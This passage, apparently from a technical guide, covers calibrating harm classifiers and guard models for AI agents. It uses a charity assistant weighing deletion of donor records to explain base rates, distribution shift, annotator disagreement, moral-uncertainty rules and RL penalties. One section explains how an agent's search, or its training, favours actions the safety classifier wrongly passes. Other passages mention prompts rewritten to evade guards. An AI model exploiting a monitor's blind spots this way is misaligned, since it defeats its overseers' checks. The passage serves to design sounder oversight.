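Suppose the charity switches to a classifier that learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases and is calibrated on that mix. It gives the deletion a score of 0.90. In the charity's real work, only 1% of proposed actions are harmful. The correction multiplies the odds:

corrected odds = score odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A score of 0.90 gives odds of 0.90/0.10 = 9. The training odds are 1 and the real base-rate odds are 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. The assistant would have declined if it had taken the score at face value, but at 8% it should ask.

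Counting actions gives the same answer. A score of 0.90 on a balanced set means that harmful actions get this score nine times as often as harmless ones. If 9% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones get it, then among 10,000 real proposals, 9 of the 100 harmful actions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones will have this score. Of those 108 actions, 9 are harmful, or about 8%.

The same correction turns the repaired score of 0.32 from Hu's temperature into about 0.5%, so the assistant can proceed after all. The repair has to come first because the correction assumes that the score was right for the old mix.

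The base rate must also cover the same range of actions as the training set. If the classifier learned only from deletions, half of them wrongful, the charity needs the share of deletions that are wrongful. If that share were 10%, a score of 0.90 would mean a 50% chance that the deletion is wrongful. Some guards assume a base rate in their formula. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text and converts the comparison into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common.

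Finding the real base rate is harder than the arithmetic. The share of actions that a classifier flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using cases that both people and the model have labelled to estimate the model's error rates, and then correcting for them. In the earlier calculation with TS-Guard, the checker flagged about 8.2% of calls when only 1% were harmful. It catches 89.5% of harmful calls and flags 7.4% of harmless ones, so

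base rate = (8.2% − 7.4%) / (89.5% − 7.4%) ≈ 1%

This works only if the error rates are accurate. If the true false-alarm rate were 8.0% instead of 7.4%, the same flags would imply a base rate of about 0.2%. For rare harms, the charity would do better to have people label a random sample that includes actions the classifier let through.

The correction also assumes that only the mix has changed and that harmful actions still look the way they did in training. Afrin and Shihab tested an automatic version that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It helped in simulations where only the mix changed, but when they moved repaired scores between real tasks, in 49% of cases it made the Brier score worse than leaving the scores alone, more often than any other method they tried.

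### What tests of guard models and judges have found

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found guard models overconfident, tested nine models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for judging users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging replies, at 11.4%. Several models made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%.

Calibration was worse on adversarial prompts, which are rewritten to get past safety measures. WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught and the share of flags that were right.) Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the replies. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr.

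Recalibrating the scores helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small benchmark and used it on the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, but MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled cases. It gives the model a blank input, records the probability the model assigns to each label, and divides later probabilities by those values. On prompts, this lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

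Hu got much better results in 2026 by fitting one temperature per model, which reduced the ECE of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The two studies used different models, but their results probably differ mainly because of where the labelled cases came from. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled test items and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues mostly tested theirs on benchmarks they hadn't used to fit it.

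Hu's seven benchmarks included the ETHICS moral judgements, so the study is unusually relevant to moral classifiers. All six general models were overconfident. Their stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities behind their answers, but those probabilities better identified which answers were likely to be wrong. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models in the main ranking, but it missed 54% of the harmful content. On the benchmarks other than ETHICS, four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than the general models, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed about half of the harmful items.

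Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, including newer ones, on seven benchmarks:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three measures, and its log loss suggests that some of its mistakes were extremely confident. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average result for ranking unsafe text above safe text, but the worst ECE of these five. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, so its lead needs independent testing.

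These figures don't show that guards have improved since 2024. On XSTest, which both studies used, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9% in the older study and 7.7% in the newer one. The test procedure alone seems able to cause a difference that large, so only comparisons within a study are very informative.

Lek and colleagues also paired the same safe reply with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the reply 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt, although its task was to judge the reply. A tool-call checker with the same bias might give a high score to a harmless action because the request sounded alarming.

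Language models that judge other models' answers are often overconfident too. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) had 14 models pick the better of two answers and state their confidence. The expected calibration error ranged from 11.8% for Qwen3-235B to 74.2% for Mistral-Nemo, with GPT-4o at 39.3%. More recent models can do well, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found when they tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. But five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The questions were about mathematics, spatial reasoning and obscure facts, so the good results may not carry over to judgements about harm.

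Some developers now design checkers to be well calibrated. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of a reply before it is complete, using the probabilities that the language model assigns to possible next words. It reached an ECE of 2.5% on one dataset when monitoring one model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe, a small model that takes little compute, to estimate how likely a judge's verdict is to be correct. The probe was better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence or estimates from repeated sampling.

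### When the cases change

A good result on last year's actions is only weak evidence that the confidence score can be trusted on this year's. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a harm score from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on prompts from other sources. On familiar prompts, its AUROC was 0.985 and its ECE was 0.045. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial and ordinary prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.850, which is still useful, but the ECE rose to 0.366. The score still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its values were badly wrong as probabilities.

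Recalibrating the score on familiar prompts improved its calibration on most new prompts but worsened it on others. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on the familiar prompts from 0.045 to 0.009. On prompts translated out of English and back, where the original score was already well calibrated, it raised the ECE from 0.041 to 0.171. When Luo and colleagues encoded both the harmful and the harmless prompts, the AUROC dropped to about 0.5, which is no better than chance, so the score had no useful ranking for recalibration to preserve.

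Developers can also cause the shift. Some classifiers read a text as an embedding, a list of numbers produced by another model, and updating that model changes the numbers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates such updates by adding noise to the embeddings. Calibration error grew from 6.1% to 26.9%, and at the largest change, high-confidence predictions were right only 36% of the time. An operator who updates the underlying model should therefore assume the old calibration no longer holds.

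A threshold can exceed its false-alarm limit even when only the harmless cases change. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a limit set on curated prompts may not hold for real users' messages. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms produced 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection.

The charity can't fix this just by collecting more unlabelled actions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example that fits the donor records. Suppose two charities have requests, databases and scores that look identical, but one forbids a quarter of such deletions and the other three quarters. A repair that uses no labels from either must give both the same probability, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them.

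A few labelled cases from the area where a classifier will be used can help correct its confidence scores. Afrin and Shihab had language models judge the correctness of answers in eight areas, from arithmetic to summaries, then applied corrections fitted in one area to the scores in another. In their main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling from the old area made the Brier score worse 34% of the time, and temperature scaling did so 13% of the time. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled cases from the new area reduced this to 9%. Each area had only 40 items, so the individual results are noisy. Sixteen labels are also too few to confirm a risk below 2%, though they can reveal a large error in the scores.

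A better probability score didn't always lead to better decisions. In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on the other areas and kept a fixed rule that accepted answers with a confidence of 0.5 or more. The average cost per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728 because many scores fell below 0.5 and the share of accepted answers halved. After a repair, the charity should check the cost of its decisions as well as the ECE.

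### Ensembles and novelty detectors

An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same action. The agent can average their scores, or treat a wide disagreement as a reason to ask. If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful actions, both would miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but the full 10% if they missed the same actions.

Asking one model the same question several times is a poor way to measure its confidence. Tian and colleagues sampled each judge ten times and used how often its verdicts agreed as its confidence score. For GPT-4o, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 47.1%, worse than the 39.3% for its stated confidence. They then built a system in which another language model reads the verdicts and reasons of several judges before deciding. They report that it was better calibrated and more accurate than simpler ways of combining votes.

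Different models can also make the same mistake. Biswas tested three detectors from two companies, and all three confidently let through the same type of planted instruction. The charity's two classifiers may agree that a deletion is safe only because they learned from similar data. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of them must be wrong.

A novelty detector estimates how much an input differs from cases familiar to the classifier. If the charity's database used an unfamiliar command format, the detector could warn the assistant not to rely on the 0.4. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests such a detector on models that make predictions from tables of data. In controlled tests, its AUROC for detecting a shift rose from 0.5, when nothing had changed, to 1.0, when the change was catastrophic. The detector mostly ignored small harmless changes but gave false alarms on large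 ones. The paper proves that any monitor of this general type has this weakness.

A novelty detector might flag a new but harmless database format and trigger a stream of questions to the manager. Missing a harmful action is more dangerous. The harmful tool calls in AgentDojo looked like ordinary office actions, so the detector might not flag them. A flag can justify trusting the confidence score less, but the absence of a flag is no reason to trust it more.

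### When the agent's own search finds the misses

The agent can cause a shift by itself, even if the world stays the same. Calibration usually uses a sample of ordinary proposals, but the agent searches for the action with the highest reward, the number it is trying to maximise. If harmful actions tend to have high rewards, that search favours the actions that the classifier wrongly passes.

Suppose the agent considers 20 harmful candidates, and the classifier misses each of them independently 10% of the time. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%. If the harmful options have the highest reward, the agent picks one that got through. With 5 harmful candidates, the chance that at least one gets through would be 41%. To keep that chance at 10% with 20 candidates, the classifier could miss only about 0.5% of harmful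 actions.

This failure is easy to overlook because harmful options are rare. If 1% of all options are harmful, an agent has to consider about 2,000 to encounter 20 harmful ones. Only about 0.1% of the options that pass the classifier are harmful, so a random sample of them would look very safe. But the agent doesn't choose at random, and its final choice would be harmful 88% of the time.

These figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment, and they depend on two assumptions. The first is that the classifier's misses are independent. If the 20 candidates were rewordings of one deletion and the classifier treated them all alike, the chance would stay at 10%. The second is that harmful options tend to earn more reward. If reward were unrelated to harm, the agent's choice would be no riskier than an option picked at random from those that passed. The second assumption could easily hold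 for the office assistant. If it is rewarded for freeing storage, permanently deleting the records would earn more than archiving them.

An agent that proposes only one action may have already searched for the classifier's mistakes during training. If training rewards actions that pass the classifier and score well, the agent can learn which kinds of action the classifier wrongly approves and propose them on the first attempt. Afrin and Shihab kept the judged answers fixed in their tests, so they did not measure how much such training would worsen calibration.

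The order of the steps greatly affects the chance of harm. If the agent filters all its candidates through the classifier and takes the best one left, the chance of harm in the example is 88%. If it first picks its best candidate, submits only that one, and asks the manager when the classifier flags it, the chance is 10%. Adding a second checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's would lower these chances to 18% and 1%.

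Letting the agent revise and resubmit brings the problem back, because each new version is another chance for a miss. Mou and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks when they could revise after a warning, so a designer might allow revisions but limit the number of attempts. The charity should also take some of its labelled cases from the actions the assistant finally chose, and collect new cases whenever the assistant's training or reward changes.

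## When people disagree about the norm itself

Calibration compares scores with labels, so it assumes that each action has a correct label. In the dispute over the old donor records, the charity's ten staff members all know the facts but disagree about the norm. Six think deleting them is fine because it protects the donors' privacy, while four object because it would erase the record of families who gave for decades. Whoever labels this deletion has to take a side, and no later discovery will show that the label was wrong.

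The score can still have a definite meaning if the designer specifies whose judgement it predicts. It could predict the share of a named group who would object. A score of 0.4 is then accurate if about 40% of the staff object to this deletion, which the charity can check by asking them. Or it could predict the verdict of a named authority, such as the trustees or a written policy. Each action then has one label again, so the ordinary calibration checks apply. The two scores can be very different. If the trustees always side with the donors' families, the same deletion should score 0.4 for the staff and close to 1 for the trustees.

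For an office assistant at a charity, the authority's decision is usually a better target than the share of people who object, because the charity has people whose job is to settle such questions. The share of objectors is more useful when nobody has settled the question, or when the agent serves people with no common authority.

### Two scores of 0.4

Now suppose the staff agree about the norm but a fact is missing. There is a 40% chance that an auditor has asked for the old gift history. If so, all ten would object to the deletion, and if not, none would. The expected number of objectors is four, the same as in the dispute over privacy, and a classifier could reasonably return 0.4 for both.

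The assistant should treat uncertainty about the facts differently from disagreement about the norm. Under the charity's scoring, asking the manager carries a penalty of 2 points. Suppose that searching the inbox for an auditor's letter carries a penalty of 0.1 and always settles whether there is an audit. If the audit is the only open question, the assistant knows what to do after searching, for a total penalty of 0.1. If the staff disagree about the norm, the search changes nobody's mind and the assistant still has to ask, for a total penalty of 2.1. It also has to ask the right person, because a randomly chosen colleague would object four times in ten, and the answer would depend on which colleague it asked.

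A model that predicts each person's answer could, in principle, distinguish the two cases. It would give every staff member about a 40% chance of objecting when the audit is in doubt, but in the dispute it would put four people near 100% and six near zero. A clear split is good evidence of a dispute, but a uniform 40% might only mean that the model has too little information about these people.

Labels can also differ because somebody misread the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three causes of disagreement among annotators, the people or models that label examples. Mistakes in doing the task call for better training and quality control, vague wording calls for a clearer policy, and differences in values call for deliberation about whose views to include. To find the cause, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues fit a small, readable model to each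 annotator's past labels, using 483 concepts such as "ammunition". Comparing these models shows which concepts lead one annotator but not another to answer "unsafe". The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with more than 80% accuracy.

The researchers concede that disagreements over vague wording are hard to separate from disagreements over values. If the charity's policy requires "respectful" treatment of donors, someone could clarify whether erasing a family's history counts as respectful, but that would settle the dispute in favour of one side.

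### What majority labels do to calibration

Developers usually resolve disagreement by majority vote, so the deletion gets the label "harmless". A classifier that correctly predicts the 6–4 split then looks underconfident, because it gave only 60% probability to a label that now counts as fully correct.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues measured how large this distortion can be in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They used about 1,500 pairs of sentences, and for each pair 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. A perfect predictor of those votes had an expected calibration error of 0.25 against the majority labels, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had 0.14. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the real votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. With two labels, that distance is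 the gap between the predicted and actual share of votes for a label.

Recalibrating a classifier on majority labels can worsen its calibration against individual annotators' labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. Temperature scaling made the model more confident about these divided cases. It reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

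The remedy is to fit the correction to individual labels. On four benchmarks of images and sentence pairs, Tao and colleagues' best method cut the error against individual labels by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling. When they fitted only a temperature, one randomly drawn label per case worked as well as the full set of votes. None of the benchmarks concerned morality, and two used simulated votes. Still, the result suggests that the charity could recalibrate by showing each past action to just one randomly chosen colleague. Measuring the split on any single action would take many more people.

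*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating the share of annotators who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct. If judges make independent mistakes and each is right more often than not, a 60% majority among a thousand of them is almost certainly right, so 0.6 is much too low. This is a good objection for factual questions, such as whether the charity has a backup. It is weaker for the dispute over the records because, even if moral questions have correct answers, people brought up with similar values probably don't make independent mistakes about them.

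### Predicting who would object

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, had two tasks, predicting the spread of labels for an item and predicting the label each annotator would choose. The individual predictions contain more information, because they can be combined to get the spread. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) predicted each annotator's labels by showing language models examples of that person's earlier labels, then combined the predictions to estimate the spread. The individual predictions were effective, and the combined estimates were competitive.

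The 40% figure also doesn't show who would object, which may matter more. If the four objectors are the only staff members who know the donors' families, the manager might give their view extra weight. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that makes this kind of weighting explicit. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system learned to predict each annotator's rating of a new comment from the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and traits such as age, gender and politics.

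The operator then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median jury's result. It also reports how often other juries would have decided differently.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this system. Compared with the annotators of a large toxicity dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The change in membership altered 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-step scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. An error of 0.62 is still large for a system meant to represent particular people. Whoever picks the jury also has a lot of control over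 the verdict, although someone who uses majority voting makes the same choice without noticing.

The agent could also lay out the reasons behind the disagreement. Kaleido, the model from *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation. For the donor records, it might list the donors' right to privacy and a duty to honour past supporters. That would help the manager see what the dispute is about, but not how much weight to give each reason.

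Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, used Kaleido to help select 150 mostly borderline requests to an AI system. A hundred people in the United States rated how harmful each request was, from 0 to 100. The researchers then tested how well models could predict a person's ratings of requests held back for the test:

| Method | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, shown that person's other ratings | 19.5 |
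| GPT-5, shown the group's average ratings | 25.6 |
| WildGuard's probability of harm | 36.4 |
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| WildGuard's yes-or-no label | 40.3 |

WildGuard, a dedicated guard model, predicted individuals' judgments little better than guessing would, and its yes-or-no label did worse. It wasn't designed to predict them, but an operator who reads its probability as the share of people who would object is making a serious mistake.

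Demographic facts are a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. In the same data, traits such as education, politics and moral outlook explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained about 27%. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) calls the evidence for using demographics mixed. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that people's moral values and rating habits predict their safety labels better, but are costly to collect. As a compromise, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) proposes a short description of what a person cares about. These profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in the person's ratings, but the loss can matter. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1's error was 23.3 points with such a profile and 19.6 with the ratings themselves. A charity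 with ten staff could collect the ratings, but a company with a million users would probably need the profiles.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives a reason to collect people's votes rather than ask a language model how many people would object, even though asking a model is easier. The models it tested agreed with people on dilemmas where most people agreed, but failed to reproduce the range of views on divisive dilemmas, where the agent needs the estimate. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values substantially narrowed the gap between their answers and people's.

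An agent can also treat predicted disagreement among people as a warning. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a classifier withholds its label when its output is far from the predicted distribution of human votes. Under this rule alone, the classifier would still label a disputed case if its output and the predicted votes were both split 60–40, so the researchers also tested a version that penalises uncertain outputs.

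### Rules for acting under moral uncertainty

Even a perfect prediction of who would object doesn't determine what an agent should do. Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right. The person has a credence in each theory, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory gives every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how strong the reasons for that option are. AI researchers sometimes use the share of people who hold a view as its credence. This is a choice about fairness, because popularity is weak evidence that a view is correct.

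Suppose the charity has 70% credence in a privacy view, on which deleting the records is worth +1, and 30% in a loyalty view, on which it is worth −10. Leaving the records alone is worth 0 on both. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which for the deletion is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

This is below zero, so the assistant should leave the records alone. Deleting them would be better only if the credence in the loyalty view were below 1/11, or about 9%, which is the same threshold as when one mistake is ten times as bad as its opposite.

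A rival rule, known as My Favourite Theory, follows whichever theory has the highest credence. It permits the deletion because the privacy view has 70%. Choosing the option that is most likely to be right gives the same answer here. Both rules ignore how much is at stake, which matters more once the locked archive is an option:

| Option | Privacy view (70%) | Loyalty view (30%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
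|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Archive | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.41 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Archiving has the highest expected value, but neither view ranks it first, so an agent following My Favourite Theory could never choose it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use a starker case, in which Susan can give a medicine to a person, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She doesn't know whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the medicine seems clearly the right choice, because it would be only slightly wrong either way, while each alternative has a 50% chance of being extremely wrong.

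My Favourite Theory also depends on how one counts theories. If the privacy view were counted as three slightly different views with about 23% credence each, the loyalty view would become the favourite and the verdict would flip, even though nobody had changed their mind about the records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Johan Gustafsson, one of the rule's main defenders, gave it up in 2022. He had found that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory the person takes seriously.

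The positive argument for expected choiceworthiness is that moral and factual doubt should count alike. Sophie thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and is unsure whether chickens are. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it would be bizarre for her decision to depend on which it is. This is consistent with treating the two scores of 0.4 differently. If Sophie has to decide now, the same probabilities and stakes should lead to the same choice. If she can investigate first, what she should look into depends on the source of her doubt.

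Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever the person believes about them. A designer can't build an agent that follows this rule without already knowing which principles are true.

### Comparing theories and containing extreme ones

The figure of −2.3 makes sense only if +1 and −10 are on the same scale. If the loyalty view's −10 were worth only −2 in the privacy view's units, the deletion would score +0.1 and be better than leaving the records alone. There is no established rate for converting between the two views' units, and some philosophers conclude that no such rate exists.

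One reply is to look for common ground. If both views agree on how bad it is to leak a donor's address, that harm can serve as the shared unit. This works for views that share values, but less well for comparing utilitarianism, which ranks actions by their effect on total well-being, with Kantian ethics, which judges them by whether they break a duty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that all theories make claims about a single scale of choiceworthiness. Critics doubt this because many theories only rank options or sort them into permitted and forbidden.

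Another reply is to rescale each theory's numbers to the same spread, so that its influence is proportional to its credence. The result depends heavily on which options the designer uses to measure the spread. If the designer counts only deleting and leaving alone, the loyalty view's 10-point gap shrinks to the size of the privacy view's 1-point gap, and the view with 70% credence wins. If the designer counts all the choices the assistant might face, the loyalty view can still have a large influence on this one, provided its gaps are small in most other choices.

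Voting needs only each theory's ranking of the options. Under the Borda rule, with three options, an option gets 2 points for each theory that ranks it first, 1 for second and 0 for last, weighted by credence in the theory. Deleting gets 1.4, archiving 1.0 and leaving alone 0.6. Voting therefore permits the deletion, because rankings don't include how terrible it is under the loyalty view. Bargaining would give each theory less weight in decisions where little is at stake under that theory, in exchange for more weight where the stakes are higher.

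Expected choiceworthiness has the opposite weakness, since one extreme theory can determine the result. Suppose the charity has 1% credence in a view on which destroying any record is worth −1,000. That view alone subtracts 10 points from a deletion's expected value, which is enough to rule out a deletion worth +5 on every other view. If the view treats the wrong as infinite, any credence above zero is enough to rule it out. A person will usually also have some tiny credence that an option is infinitely wrong and some that it is infinitely right, which makes its expected value undefined. If that holds for every option, including doing nothing, the rule can't be used to choose between them.

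MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the problem isn't special to morality, because tiny chances of infinite stakes cause the same trouble under factual uncertainty. That may be a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone designing an agent. They also suggest treating absolute prohibitions as rankings and combining these by the Borda rule, which limits the prohibitions' influence.

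The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two other solutions. One is to ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and the ignored risks add up when software acts thousands of times a day. The other is to cap the numbers. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, then certain killing is always forbidden, but a risk of up to 10% is permissible if enough lives are at stake. Caps have odd effects near the limit, where saving more people adds almost no value. For an office assistant that handles files and emails, capping how much any one view can subtract seems reasonable despite these effects, because the rule then gives usable answers.

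### What learning agents did with these rules

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built some of these rules into agents that learn by trial and error. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. Utilitarianism counted all harms, while a deontological theory, based on rules about conduct, counted only harms the agent caused. The researchers varied the credence in each theory and the number of people on the track.

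In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and casts votes for or against actions from a fixed budget. The agent weights each learner's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Because learners can save votes for later decisions, the method somewhat resembles bargaining. In a single trolley problem, however, each learner used all its votes on its preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When one budget had to cover two problems in a row, the learners saved some votes if the stakes in the first were low, and the number of people began to affect the result.

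Nash voting also failed to compromise. In one grid, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley into two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, X people hit | −X | 0 |

Diverting is a natural compromise when the credences are close and X is large. Under Nash voting, the agent either pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor training artefacts. It sometimes diverted when the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was partly responsible for the failure to compromise.

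Variance voting removes the tactics by computing the votes directly from each theory's values:

vote for action a = sum over theories of credence × (value of a − average value) / typical spread

The typical spread is a standard deviation, computed from the variance averaged over the situations the agent encounters, so a theory still gets a stronger vote when a decision has unusually high stakes for it. Variance voting responded to the number of people on the track and chose the compromise when credences were similar.

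Variance voting, which divides each theory's values by their spread, can change its choice when an option that no theory would pick is added. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to the deontological theory, and in many cases this switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. As a simplified example, suppose there are five people on the main track and one on the other, and the spread comes from this decision alone. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the action raises that threshold to about 89%, because the spread of the utilitarian values grows so much that the 4-point difference between diverting and doing nothing counts for very little.

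Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to Arrow's theorem, which implies that no deterministic voting rule can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid letting one theory decide every outcome. A designer therefore has to decide which failure would do the least damage. Sensitivity to irrelevant options is a serious defect in an agent that generates its own list of options, because adding an absurd one could change what the agent does. The experiments used tiny worlds with hand-written values, so they show flaws in the rules but not how often those flaws would matter in an office.

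The agents in those experiments also kept their credences fixed within each episode. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary with the situation and even with the action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either one patient or a store of insulin. The robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin.

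Szabo and Modgil prove that this can make an agent reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose an agent starts with equal credence in two theories. The first values option A at 10 and option B at 9, and the second values them at 2 and 1. If the first theory's weight falls to 9% for A but stays at 50% for B, A scores about 2.7 and B scores 5. Szabo and Modgil don't necessarily see this as a fault. They regard it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But an unreliable forecast about the blockade is a reason to doubt how many lives the insulin would save, not utilitarianism. If the robot can estimate that uncertainty, it can avoid the reversal by including the uncertainty in the forecast and leaving its credences unchanged.

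## Penalising suspect actions or ruling them out

An agent can usually choose among several actions, and the designer has to weigh the benefit of each against the moral classifier's score. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers write the benefit of an action as Q, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts well afterwards.

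A soft penalty lowers Q in proportion to the score:

new Q = Q − penalty weight × score

A hard penalty subtracts a large constant, but only when the score passes a threshold:

new Q = Q − large constant, if score > threshold; otherwise new Q = Q

Suppose deleting the old donor records is worth 5 points to the charity, moving them to the locked archive is worth 4, and leaving them alone is worth 0. The penalty weight is 100, the number of points lost if a deletion is wrongful. The hard penalty subtracts 1,000 points from any action the classifier scores above 0.3.

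| Action | Q | Score | Q after soft penalty | Q after hard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 5 | 0.40 | −35 | −995 |
| Archive | 4 | 0.10 | −6 | 4 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0.02 | −2 | 0 |

The assistant leaves the records alone under the soft penalty but archives them under the hard one, and archiving is probably what the manager would want. The soft penalty went wrong because it used one weight for every action. The manager can undo a wrongful archiving, so the weight for that mistake might be 5 instead of 100. Archiving would then be worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, which is more than leaving the records alone.

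The hard penalty worked partly by luck. If the deletion had scored 0.29, it would have kept its full 5 points and been chosen, despite an expected loss of 29.

If the classifier's scores are true probabilities, each action's penalty is weighted correctly, and harm simply subtracts from reward, then the soft penalty gives each action's expected value, so no other rule does better on average. In practice, classifier scores are rarely true probabilities.

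### Where the penalty enters

Policy shaping changes Q when the agent chooses an action, as in the table. The designer needs a score for every candidate action before the agent acts, and a weight in the same units as Q. The weight is easy to change later, but the classifier has to score each action without information about its consequences.

With reward shaping, the designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward each time it takes a flagged action in training, and the agent gradually learns to avoid such actions. Only the actions the agent takes need scores, and those scores can reflect the consequences. The penalty also lowers the value of a harmless step that usually leads to a harmful one. But the agent has to do some harm in training to learn this, and changing the penalty's weight means training the agent again.

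With either method, someone has to choose the weight. The alternative is to set a limit on average harm and let an algorithm find the weight that meets it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the algorithm maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

*Safe RLHF* (2023) used this method to train language models on human preferences. The cost is a model's estimate of how harmful a response is, and the penalty weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, which rises while the running average of the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

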